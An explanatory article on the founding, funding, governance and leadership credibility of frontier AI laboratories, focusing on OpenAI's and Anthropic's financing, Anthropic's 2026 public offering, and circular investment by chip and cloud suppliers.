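# How frontier AI laboratories are funded, staffed and governed, and how far their leaders can be trusted

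## The laboratories, their histories and the basic terms

A frontier laboratory trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Roughly ten organisations in the United States, Europe and China are frontier laboratories or are trying to become one. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). A few people lead these laboratories. Many of them once worked together, and distrust of an earlier laboratory's leaders played a part in the founding of several laboratories.

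Two scarce inputs limit who can join. The first is capital for compute, the chips and data-centre capacity on which AI models train and run. A laboratory has to pay for compute long before customers pay for the result. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 against costs of $34 billion, nearly half of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. These figures come from accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron brought to light, as summarised in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a commentary on the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public, counts about $141 billion raised so far against compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. Future sales and further investment would have to cover the difference.

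The other input is people who have already trained models of this size. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz left OpenAI for a new company, Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI early in 2026 and had joined Meta by August. By the same month, Google had lost Noam Shazeer, who jointly led work on Gemini, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). These moves show that rival laboratories compete for the same people, but a few well-known cases can't show how many such people there are.

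Investors also back laboratories because of who works there. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia took a substantial stake in Safe Superintelligence, which expected the money to increase its compute tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). The laboratory had no product, so it could offer investors little except its founder Ilya Sutskever, its researchers and their ideas.

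### Equity, boards and public benefit corporations

Equity is ownership of part of a company, usually held as shares. A laboratory that spends more than it earns can sell new shares to investors and promise shares to researchers as part of their pay. Each new share shrinks the percentage that existing owners hold, an effect called dilution.

A valuation is the price of a whole company implied by what investors pay for a part of it. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each, which valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, so the buyers of about a twentieth of the company set the price for all of it. The next day, buyers on the stock exchange briefly paid almost $115 a share, and the valuation passed $2 trillion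 before falling back, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The higher valuation did not give Anthropic any more money.

The board of directors is the small group with legal authority over a company. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Shareholders normally elect the directors, with one vote for each share, but a company can create share classes with different rights, so the people who supply its money need not control it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class A shares with one vote each and Class N shares with none. The two classes are otherwise almost identical, and Class N belongs mainly to strategic business partners. Other classes of Anthropic's shares carry votes but no claim on profits.

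A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic is one, incorporated in Delaware, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a purpose written into its charter. Delaware law does not specify how much weight each should get, and only shareholders can sue over the balance. A company can also change the purpose. Willison (2026) found in the incorporation documents that Anthropic's 2021 charter committed it to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

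A nonprofit, by contrast, has no owners and no shares to sell, and it must spend what it has on its stated purpose. That restriction set off the first fight for control of a frontier laboratory.

### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Google bought the company in 2014.

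OpenAI began the following year, largely in reaction to Google. Its founders included Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator; the entrepreneur Elon Musk; the engineer Greg Brockman; and Sutskever, whom they hired away from Google. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk had spent weeks discussing their fear that profit-seeking corporations, especially Google, would control AI. Musk later told a court that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. The fear of Google is better attested than this anecdote, which is Musk's memory of a conversation eleven years earlier, offered in a lawsuit he had brought himself.

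The founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit, and Musk gave it about $38 million. By 2017 they had concluded that advanced AI would cost more than a nonprofit could raise, and they discussed adding a for-profit company. They had to decide who would own it and who would be its chief executive. Musk wanted majority control, and both he and Altman wanted to be chief executive.

Emails released in the litigation show how the talks broke down. In September 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to sole and absolute control over AGI, and that the negotiation had shown how much such control mattered to him. He told Altman that he and Brockman did not understand why Altman cared so much about the title of chief executive, and that Altman's stated reasons had changed. Musk answered that he would stop funding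 OpenAI unless the others committed to staying with the nonprofit. He left in 2018. These messages deserve more weight than anything the participants said afterwards, because the writers were still colleagues and nobody had sued. They also record doubts about both Musk and Altman that neither man's later account makes clear.

Musk sued in 2024, and the case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He argued that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a money-making business without his knowledge. Altman and OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit permanently, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he had failed to get control. Altman testified that the founders had not wanted AGI "under the control of any one person". He also accused Musk of failing to keep his own promises to OpenAI. The jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too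 late, and the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Because the verdict concerned only the deadline, it did not settle whether the founders had made the promise that Musk described, or whether anyone had broken it.

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019. Its nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, controls the commercial company, which has been a public benefit corporation since 2025. Altman is chief executive and Brockman is president. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days.

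### The laboratories that followed

Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, as the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela had been its vice-president of safety and policy, according to Contrary Research, a site run by an investment firm. Dario is now Anthropic's chief executive, and Daniela is its president and chairs its board.

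Musk launched xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, which he had helped to start. SpaceX, his rocket company, has owned xAI since February 2026, and he leads both. Sutskever, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. He still heads it. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and was leading it in September 2026, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*.

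Meta had run a research laboratory since 2013. In 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, formed a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and brought in Alexandr Wang to lead it. Wang, who is Meta's chief AI officer, had co-founded Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. In October 2026, when Wang was 29, he and Zuckerberg described on a podcast how the group grew out of a single phone call. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) also reports from the podcast that Meta's finance chief had warned of very bad financial consequences if the venture failed.

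The French company Mistral also grew out of earlier laboratories. Arthur Mensch, from DeepMind, founded it in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta, and became chief executive. The leading Chinese laboratories had separate origins. Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had co-founded, and staffed it largely with graduates of Chinese universities. Yang Zhilin, who has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, founded Moonshot AI in Beijing the same year and became its chief executive.

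Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, in 2023. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined Google DeepMind and Jeff Dean its chief scientist. Both held those posts until 5 August 2026, when Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as senior vice-president, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Press reports from November 2026 call Kavukcuoglu the laboratory's chief, which describes his work accurately, although he does not hold the title of chief executive. Peers argued in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day. If so, the change was smaller than it looked, and Hassabis's title had for some time been a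 poor guide to who made the decisions.

Dean left on the same day to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Three other prominent Google researchers went with him. Nolan reported that Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply the company with compute.

| Laboratory | Founded | Founders | Legal form | Main source of money |
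|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman | Division of Google | Google's profits |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Altman, Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and others | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | Outside investors; sales |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei and five others | Public benefit corporation, on the stock market | Outside investors; sales |
| xAI | 2023 | Musk and a team of researchers | Part of SpaceX | Private investors, then SpaceX |
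| Mistral | 2023 | Mensch, Lample, Lacroix | Private company | Outside investors |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Liang | Private company | High-Flyer, at its founding |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Yang and others | Private company | Outside investors, including Alibaba |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | Private company | Outside investors |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | Murati and others | Public benefit corporation | Outside investors |
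| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2025 | Zuckerberg, with Wang | Division of Meta | Meta's advertising profits |

### Competence, honesty and keeping commitments

People who ask whether a laboratory's leader is credible may be asking any of three questions, and evidence that answers one is often irrelevant to the others.

A leader is competent if they understand the technology well enough to judge what it can do and where it might fail. Published work is good evidence of this because outsiders can examine it. When Pichai promoted Kavukcuoglu, he pointed to Kavukcuoglu's 13 years at DeepMind, where he had set up the deep learning team and led work on WaveNet, which generates speech, and on DQN, which learned to play video games, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*. An employer's praise in a promotion announcement is worth little as evidence. The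 papers on both systems are more useful because they are public, though they don't show whether he keeps his word.

Leaders are honest when what they say matches what they believe at the time. A wrong forecast does not prove dishonesty, since the forecaster may have been sincere. Showing dishonesty requires evidence of what the person privately thought or knew, such as an email, a memo or testimony under oath. Sutskever's remark about Altman's changing reasons is evidence about honesty because it records a colleague's suspicion at the time, but it falls well short of showing that Altman said anything he knew to be false.

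Keeping commitments is about conduct after a promise. Someone can promise in good faith and then break the promise under pressure from investors or rivals, so a broken commitment does not by itself show that they lied. Judging whether a commitment was kept requires its wording, its date and any conditions attached. These can be hard to establish, and in Musk's lawsuit the two sides could not agree that a promise existed. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman called for AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up. Because their proposal depends on a joint agreement, it does not bind OpenAI until there is one to join, and nobody can yet count it as a commitment that either man has kept or broken.

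## How a laboratory raises money from outside investors

An outside investor gives a laboratory cash now in return for a claim on what the laboratory may be worth later. Claims differ in how much they pay if the laboratory succeeds and in how early their holders are paid if it fails. If the laboratory collapses, whatever is left goes first to lenders, then to investors with preferred shares, and then to ordinary shareholders, who usually get nothing. OpenAI began in 2015 with donors, who get nothing whether a laboratory succeeds or fails, and by 2026 the laboratories had tried almost every kind of claim.

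### Donations

In December 2015 OpenAI announced that its backers had committed $1 billion. Musk had pushed for that figure in an email a month earlier, which OpenAI published in 2024. He argued that anything near $100 million would sound hopeless beside the spending of Google and Facebook, and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." The nonprofit eventually received about $130 million in donations, less than a seventh of the announced sum. Roughly $38 million of that came from Musk, who did not make up the difference. His email set no date and was not a contract, so it is a weak basis for accusing him of breaking a promise.

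A donor gets no shares and no repayment, and if the charity closes, its remaining assets must go to another charitable purpose. In return, the leaders promise only to pursue the mission, and that promise is hard for a donor to enforce, as Musk's failed lawsuit illustrates. American nonprofits must publish a yearly tax return with their income, spending and highest salaries, which is how the public learned that OpenAI had paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016.

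### Capped profit

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that limited how much its investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set a lower limit for later investors. Its legal documents advised investors to view the money "in the spirit of a donation", since the company might never make a profit and had no duty to try. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had committed about $13 billion by 2025.

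The cap let OpenAI's leaders tell the public that extraordinary profits would belong to humanity, while telling investors that a hundredfold return was available. Both promises were easy to make while OpenAI had almost no revenue. Altman acknowledged this in May 2019, when he said OpenAI had made investors a "soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return.

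The people who set a cap can also change or remove it. In 2023 The Economist reported that OpenAI had decided to let its cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, a rate that would double it in under four years. OpenAI had removed the cap by 2025.

### Ordinary shares

Suppose investors put $10 billion into a company that everyone agrees is worth $90 billion before the investment. With the added cash, the company is worth $100 billion, so the new investors own 10% of it. The company might have had 900 million shares worth $100 each and issued another 100 million, bringing the total to one billion. A founder with 180 million shares would go from owning 20% of the company to 18%, but those shares would still be worth $18 billion. Dilution reduces existing owners' percentages, but they lose money only if the company sells the new shares for less than they are worth.

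Investors in private companies usually buy preferred shares. If the company is sold or closes, these investors get their money back before founders and staff receive anything for their ordinary shares. This protects investors in a disappointing sale but helps little in a collapse, when lenders may take everything.

Anthropic sold shares from the start. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, led its first round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. The second round raised $580 million in April 2022, mostly from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that November. Anthropic did not have to repay FTX, because FTX had bought shares rather than lent money. FTX's administrators sold the stake to other investors in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying FTX's customers.

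The sums then grew quickly. The last column of the table below shows the amount raised divided by the valuation after the investment.

| Date | Laboratory | Raised | Valuation | Part of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | 4% |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 6% |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion | 13% |
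| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7% |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion | 8% |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | 7% |
| November 2026 | Anthropic (public offering and private sale) | $117.6 billion | about $1.5 trillion | 8% |

Someone who owned 10% of Anthropic before the March 2025 round, and neither bought nor sold shares, would have owned about 7.5% after the May 2026 round, ignoring shares issued to staff and on converted loans. The stake's value would have risen from $5.8 billion to more than $70 billion, which helps explain why existing owners kept agreeing to dilution.

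Headline totals need careful reading. Gulf News' *Backed by elite VCs, Anthropic races toward Wall Street* describes OpenAI as "heading toward" $852 billion in March 2026. Amazon had agreed to pay part of its contribution only once OpenAI met certain conditions. Anthropic announced $65 billion in May, and Forge, a site for trading private companies' shares, lists $41.29 billion of it as Series H-1. The lead investors Anthropic named included the American fund manager Capital Group and GIC, which invests Singapore's national reserves. Few other kinds of investor can provide sums this large.

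Such investors are paying mostly for expected growth. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to *AI*, Parekh's (2026) newsletter analysis of its prospectus. Investors in February 2026 therefore valued the company at about 80 times its previous year's revenue. A leader raising money on those terms has to persuade investors that growth will be enormous, and has an obvious motive to believe it too. Anthropic's revenue did grow, to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone.

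A private company can also choose which numbers to publish. Laboratories favour run-rate revenue, which is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a full year. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an attempt to reconstruct the accounts before Anthropic published them, had to rely on a company-stated run rate of $47 billion. The prospectus later gave second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year, which is close to the company's figure, but outsiders could not have known that at the time.

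### Convertible notes

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. The investor can take shares instead of repayment after an agreed event, such as a later funding round, and so share in the gain if the laboratory does well. If the laboratory fails before then, the investor has a claim on its assets alongside the other creditors and ahead of every shareholder.

OpenAI's investors used notes to get rid of the profit cap. According to press reports at the time, those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not become a more conventional for-profit company within two years. The Japanese group SoftBank, which led the $40 billion round of March 2025, could reportedly cut the round to $20 billion if the change was not complete by the end of that year. OpenAI finished its restructuring in October 2025, and the capped stakes became ordinary shares.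 During 2025 its leaders argued in public that a new structure would serve the mission better. They may well have believed this, but under the reported terms OpenAI also stood to lose billions of dollars in funding if it kept the old structure.

Anthropic's notes had a different purpose. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, describes $6.2 billion of interest-free loans from Amazon that should already have converted into shares but had not, because conversion would have lifted Amazon's stake above an agreed ceiling of 12%. If the notes had reached their repayment date, Amazon could have taken cash or a deduction from what it owed Anthropic under their commercial contracts. Any notes still outstanding when Anthropic went public converted into shares.

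These instruments also led Anthropic to report a misleading net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, mostly because investors had come to value the company much more highly. If a $1 billion note can be exchanged for a fixed number of shares, and those shares come to be worth $5 billion, accounting rules make the company record a $5 billion liability and book the extra $4 billion as a loss, although no cash has left. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) explains that about $72.4 billion of Anthropic's loss arose in this way. Another $8.7 billion came from other financial instruments, also without any cash being spent. The operating loss was $693 million, and operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

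### Debt

Ordinary lenders get at most their money back with interest, however valuable the laboratory becomes, so they care mainly about how likely it is to fail. That makes borrowing from them expensive for a young laboratory. When xAI borrowed $5 billion in mid-2025, it paid around 12.5% a year on part of the debt.

Lenders accept a lower return if they can seize something valuable when a borrower defaults, such as the chips that a laboratory's work needs most. Augment describes a deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging for Anthropic in 2026. A new company borrows the money, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic, which gets the compute without appearing as the borrower. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, the new company would still own the chips and could lease them to somebody else, though possibly for much less. Broadcom,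 which helps Google make the chips, has reportedly agreed to cover part of any such shortfall in their value.

A laboratory still has to pay when a loan is kept off its books. Franzen found one equipment lease in the prospectus with about $125.2 billion of rent over five years, and a warning that missing a payment on some contracts could put Anthropic in default on others. Unlike shareholders, who can wait years for a leader's forecast to come true, landlords and lenders expect payment on set dates whether or not the forecast was right.

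### Anthropic's public offering

In a public offering, a company sells shares to anyone who wants them, and buyers can then trade them on an exchange. Public shareholders are the last to be paid if the company fails, but unlike investors in a private round, they can sell whenever the exchange is open. To go public, an American company has to disclose information about itself in a prospectus filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, and shareholders can sue over false or misleading statements in it.

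Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026, which allowed the SEC to review it before the public could. It published the prospectus on 26 October. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, describes a planned offering of 825 million shares at between $70 and $78 each. A day later the offering had grown to 980 million shares at $83. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares.

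When the deal closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that the public had paid about $93.5 billion for shares. The company received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders who were selling received the rest. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports the company's estimate that it would keep about $117 billion after fees.

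Zinner points out that $12.5 billion of this money counted against sums that Google ($10 billion) and the chip maker AMD ($2.5 billion) had already agreed to provide. Anthropic got it sooner and without the original conditions, but can draw that much less from the two companies in future.

The shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, 17% above the offer price of $83 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company arguably sold them too cheaply, since the gap comes to about $16 billion on 1.127 billion shares. But the shares closed at $88.91 the following day, which cuts the gap to less than $7 billion, and two days of trading are weak evidence of the right price.

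Before the offering, Anthropic already had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Parekh, which was nearly all that it had raised up to then. The proceeds of the offering bring the total to nearly $250 billion, before anything the company earned or spent after June. But by the start of November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Only about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fell due in the twelve months from the end of September, so the company can pay its bills for a good while.

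### What going public made Anthropic disclose

Earlier in the autumn, Anthropic had shown prospective investors a third quarter with $16.8 billion of revenue and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies a profit of about $1.8 billion. The amended prospectus of 2 November, using the measure required by law, gave revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo quotes the company's explanation that it had spent $5 billion on compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute ordered years ahead, and $2 billion on matching charitable donations by its staff. Much of the difference between the two results comes from definitions. Anthropic chose its own adjusted measure, which leaves out charitable contributions and pay in shares, so both results can be accurate.

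The filings also contain warnings that a company would be unlikely to put in an advertisement. Anthropic told investors that human reviewers may not be able to keep up with autonomous AI systems, and that a severe enough AI accident could exceed what the insurance industry can cover. It disclosed that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had demanded information from it in October. The November amendment added that Anthropic might "imminently" reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for handling dangerous capabilities. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which means that AI has greatly sped up AI research.

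Mowshowitz, who read the original prospectus closely, thinks Anthropic mentioned possible human extinction only briefly, treated controlling AI as a fairly ordinary business problem, and played down how much it would be willing to sacrifice for safety. He thinks it wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding like a normal company. This is one critic's reading, written before the November amendment, but the incentive he describes is real. Lawyers want every foreseeable risk in a prospectus because a shareholder may sue over an omission, while the people selling the shares want readers to finish it and still buy. The resulting long list of dangers in flat language is good evidence of what the company knew, but it doesn't reliably show how worried its leaders are.

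OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that on 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced it had submitted a confidential draft, had not settled the timing, and thought "it may be a while". The dismissal of Musk's lawsuit in May had removed one obstacle to an offering, although he planned to appeal. By late October Parekh expected the offering in 2027. Until then, outsiders depend on OpenAI's announcements and on leaks, which revealed its accounts for 2025.

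### Parent companies and Musk's merger

Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory do not sell shares of their own. Alphabet and Meta fund them from advertising and other profits, on a scale that independent laboratories can match only by constantly raising money. Early in 2026, Alphabet forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, and Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion. Those totals include data centres for all of each company's products, so outsiders cannot tell how much is for building frontier models.

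A large company can absorb the losses of a laboratory it owns. In 2019 Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. A stand-alone company with that debt would have needed new investors or faced its creditors. The leaders of a laboratory inside a large company have one investor to persuade, and they do it in private. Alphabet and Meta publish accounts every quarter, but these cover the whole group, so even an expensive failure in AI research can be hard to spot among much larger numbers. Outsiders therefore know less about Google DeepMind's finances than they now know about Anthropic's, even though Google has been a public company since 2004.

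A parent company's money still comes with conditions. Alphabet's and Meta's shareholders watch total spending, and the parent's chief executive can move chips or staff to another project without asking anyone at the laboratory. A laboratory with many outside investors answers to more people, but is harder for any one of them to close.

Musk took a different approach with xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026 in exchange for SpaceX shares. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. xAI had raised $20 billion from investors in January at a valuation of about $230 billion, but it was spending heavily and had far less revenue than OpenAI or Anthropic. In the takeover, xAI's investors exchanged their stakes in the laboratory for smaller stakes in a business with established income from rockets and satellite internet, so they will still own part of that business if the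 laboratory fails.

In an ordinary funding round, the buyer and the seller bargain over the price. Musk led both companies here, so the valuations are weaker evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid. Independent buyers soon priced the combined company, when SpaceX went public in June 2026. It raised $75 billion at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind, and the final total was $85.7 billion after the banks bought extra shares, according to Inquisitr. Those buyers were paying for rockets, satellites and AI together, so the price does not show what they thought xAI was worth.

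A listing brings SpaceX under the same disclosure rules as Anthropic. This is a considerable change for xAI, which did not have to publish accounts as a private company. Shareholders can also now sue Musk over his statements about xAI's progress, because those statements concern a listed company.

### Chinese laboratories

DeepSeek was first funded by High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang controlled, so he did not have to pitch to outside investors. In a July 2024 interview he said that money had never been the problem, but American restrictions on advanced chips were. A laboratory funded this way can release its models free of charge and ignore revenue as long as the fund does well, but it would have to find other funding if the fund did badly.

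It can also decide what to reveal. DeepSeek's best-known financial figure is the cost of training its V3 model, which its technical report of December 2024 put at about $5.6 million. The report stated that this covered only the official training run, at an assumed rental price for the chips, and excluded earlier research and experiments. Many news stories left out that qualification and compared the figure with American laboratories' total spending. DeepSeek published no accounts that would have allowed a proper comparison.

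Moonshot AI raised money in the more familiar way, by selling shares to technology companies and investment funds. Alibaba, the online shopping and cloud computing group, disclosed that it had paid about $800 million for some 36% of the company in the year to March 2024. At the end of 2025 Moonshot raised a further $500 million at a valuation of $4.3 billion, when Anthropic's valuation was more than forty times as high. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang, told staff that the company had more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in cash and was in no hurry to go public.

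Two of Moonshot's rivals, Zhipu and MiniMax, were less willing or less able to wait. They went public in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026, ten months before Anthropic's offering. Zhipu raised about $560 million and MiniMax about $620 million. Hong Kong lets certain technology companies list before they make a profit. Chinese venture investors commonly insist on a right to sell their shares back if a company has not gone public by an agreed date. If the company misses that date, these shareholders can become something close to creditors.

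Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, also raised money from local governments. In March 2025 investment arms of the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu together invested about 1.8 billion yuan (roughly $250 million). City governments want offices, jobs and local customers as well as a return, and Zhipu said it would use Hangzhou's investment partly to serve businesses in the surrounding region. American laboratories make similar promises to the places where they build data centres, but seldom to their shareholders.

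The Hong Kong prospectuses gave outsiders their first detailed look at the finances of a Chinese laboratory. Zhipu had revenue of 312 million yuan in 2024, about $43 million, and lost nearly 3 billion yuan. MiniMax had revenue of $30.5 million that year and lost $465 million. Part of MiniMax's loss, as with Anthropic, came from revaluing what it owed to investors as its own valuation rose. Investors bought shares in both companies despite losses many times their revenue.

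## When suppliers of chips and computing are also investors

Laboratories raise much of their money from the same companies they pay for compute. Five of the seven companies that bought non-voting shares when Anthropic went public already sold it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, according to Zinner. Critics call this circular financing, because part of what the supplier invests comes back to it as revenue.

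### How the money goes round

Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for 10% of a laboratory. At the same time, the laboratory agrees to buy $5 billion of computing capacity a year from the cloud company for four years, and must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Providing the capacity costs the cloud company $3 billion a year.

In the first year the laboratory receives $10 billion and pays back $5 billion. The cloud company reports $5 billion of revenue and $2 billion of profit. It does not report the $10 billion as a cost, because it exchanged the cash for shares, which it still owns. The growth in its sales was paid for with its own money.

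| Totals, in billions | After two years | After four years, if the laboratory keeps paying |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company: paid for shares | $10 | $10 |
| Cloud company: revenue from the laboratory | $10 | $20 |
| Cloud company: cost of providing capacity | $6 | $12 |
| Cloud company: net cash | −$6 | −$2 |
| Laboratory: cash it needed from customers or other investors to pay for compute | $0 | $10 |
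| Cloud company's share of the laboratory, before dilution | 10% | 10% |

The cloud company would break even by the end of the fourth year if its shares in the laboratory were worth only $2 billion. It can therefore afford to overpay for them, so a valuation set by a supplier is weaker evidence of a laboratory's worth than one set by an investor with nothing to sell. This matters less if the supplier could have sold the same capacity to another customer at the same price.

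Now suppose that after two years the laboratory has spent the $10 billion and still owes $5 billion a year, but its customers pay it only $2 billion a year. It can sell more shares, probably at a lower price, or ask the cloud company for easier terms. The cloud company has good reason to agree, because otherwise it would lose both a large customer and its investment.

If the laboratory stops paying and its shares become worthless, the cloud company has lost $6 billion in cash. If the company bought the equipment for all four years in advance, the loss is $12 billion, minus whatever it can earn by renting that equipment to others. An investor who sold nothing to the laboratory would have lost $10 billion.

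### OpenAI's suppliers

By the end of September 2025, Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.6 billion of the roughly $13 billion it had promised. Nearly half of OpenAI's spending that year went to Microsoft, and this was more than Microsoft had promised to invest over six years. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the company, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

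The amount a company says it will invest can be very different from the amount it pays, as Nvidia's investment in OpenAI shows. In September 2025 the two companies announced that Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems drawing at least ten gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. They had signed only a letter of intent. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of shares instead.

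Amazon began only as a supplier to OpenAI, with a $38 billion cloud contract in November 2025. Three months later it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and the two companies enlarged the cloud contract by $100 billion over eight years. Amazon had to pay $15 billion of the investment at the start and the other $35 billion only if OpenAI met certain conditions.

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, offered OpenAI its own shares instead of buying shares in OpenAI. In October 2025 it granted OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns this right in portions as it installs up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets, the last of which is $600. In effect, OpenAI gets a discount on the chips, and AMD's other shareholders pay for it because the new shares dilute their stakes.

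### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic's prospectus describes its deals in more detail than OpenAI has had to publish about its own. The table covers agreements from November 2025 onwards. It combines terms that Zinner took from the prospectus, announcements listed by AllMind, and the amended spending minimums in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Investment agreed or announced | Known payments | What Anthropic agreed to buy |
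|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion, then up to $20 billion | $10 billion, then about $10 billion at the listing | At least $121.3 billion of cloud services by 2033 |
| Amazon | $5 billion, then up to $15 billion | $5 billion | At least $110 billion of cloud services by 2036 |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion | Part of it in February 2026 | At least $44.9 billion of cloud services by 2033 |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion | Part of it in February 2026 | Nvidia chips, mostly rented through cloud companies |
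| AMD | Up to $5 billion | $2.5 billion at the listing | AMD chips, with investment tied to their delivery |
| Broadcom | No earlier ceiling | About $1 billion at the listing | $161.2 billion of equipment leases |

Microsoft and Nvidia also bought shares at the listing. Amazon had invested about $8 billion before these agreements. In April 2026 it announced up to $20 billion in later payments, but the prospectus describes only $15 billion, available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity.

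Google can postpone some of its remaining investment if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months falls below agreed targets. Anthropic has so far exceeded them. But the condition makes this money least reliable when sales are weak, which is when Anthropic would most need it.

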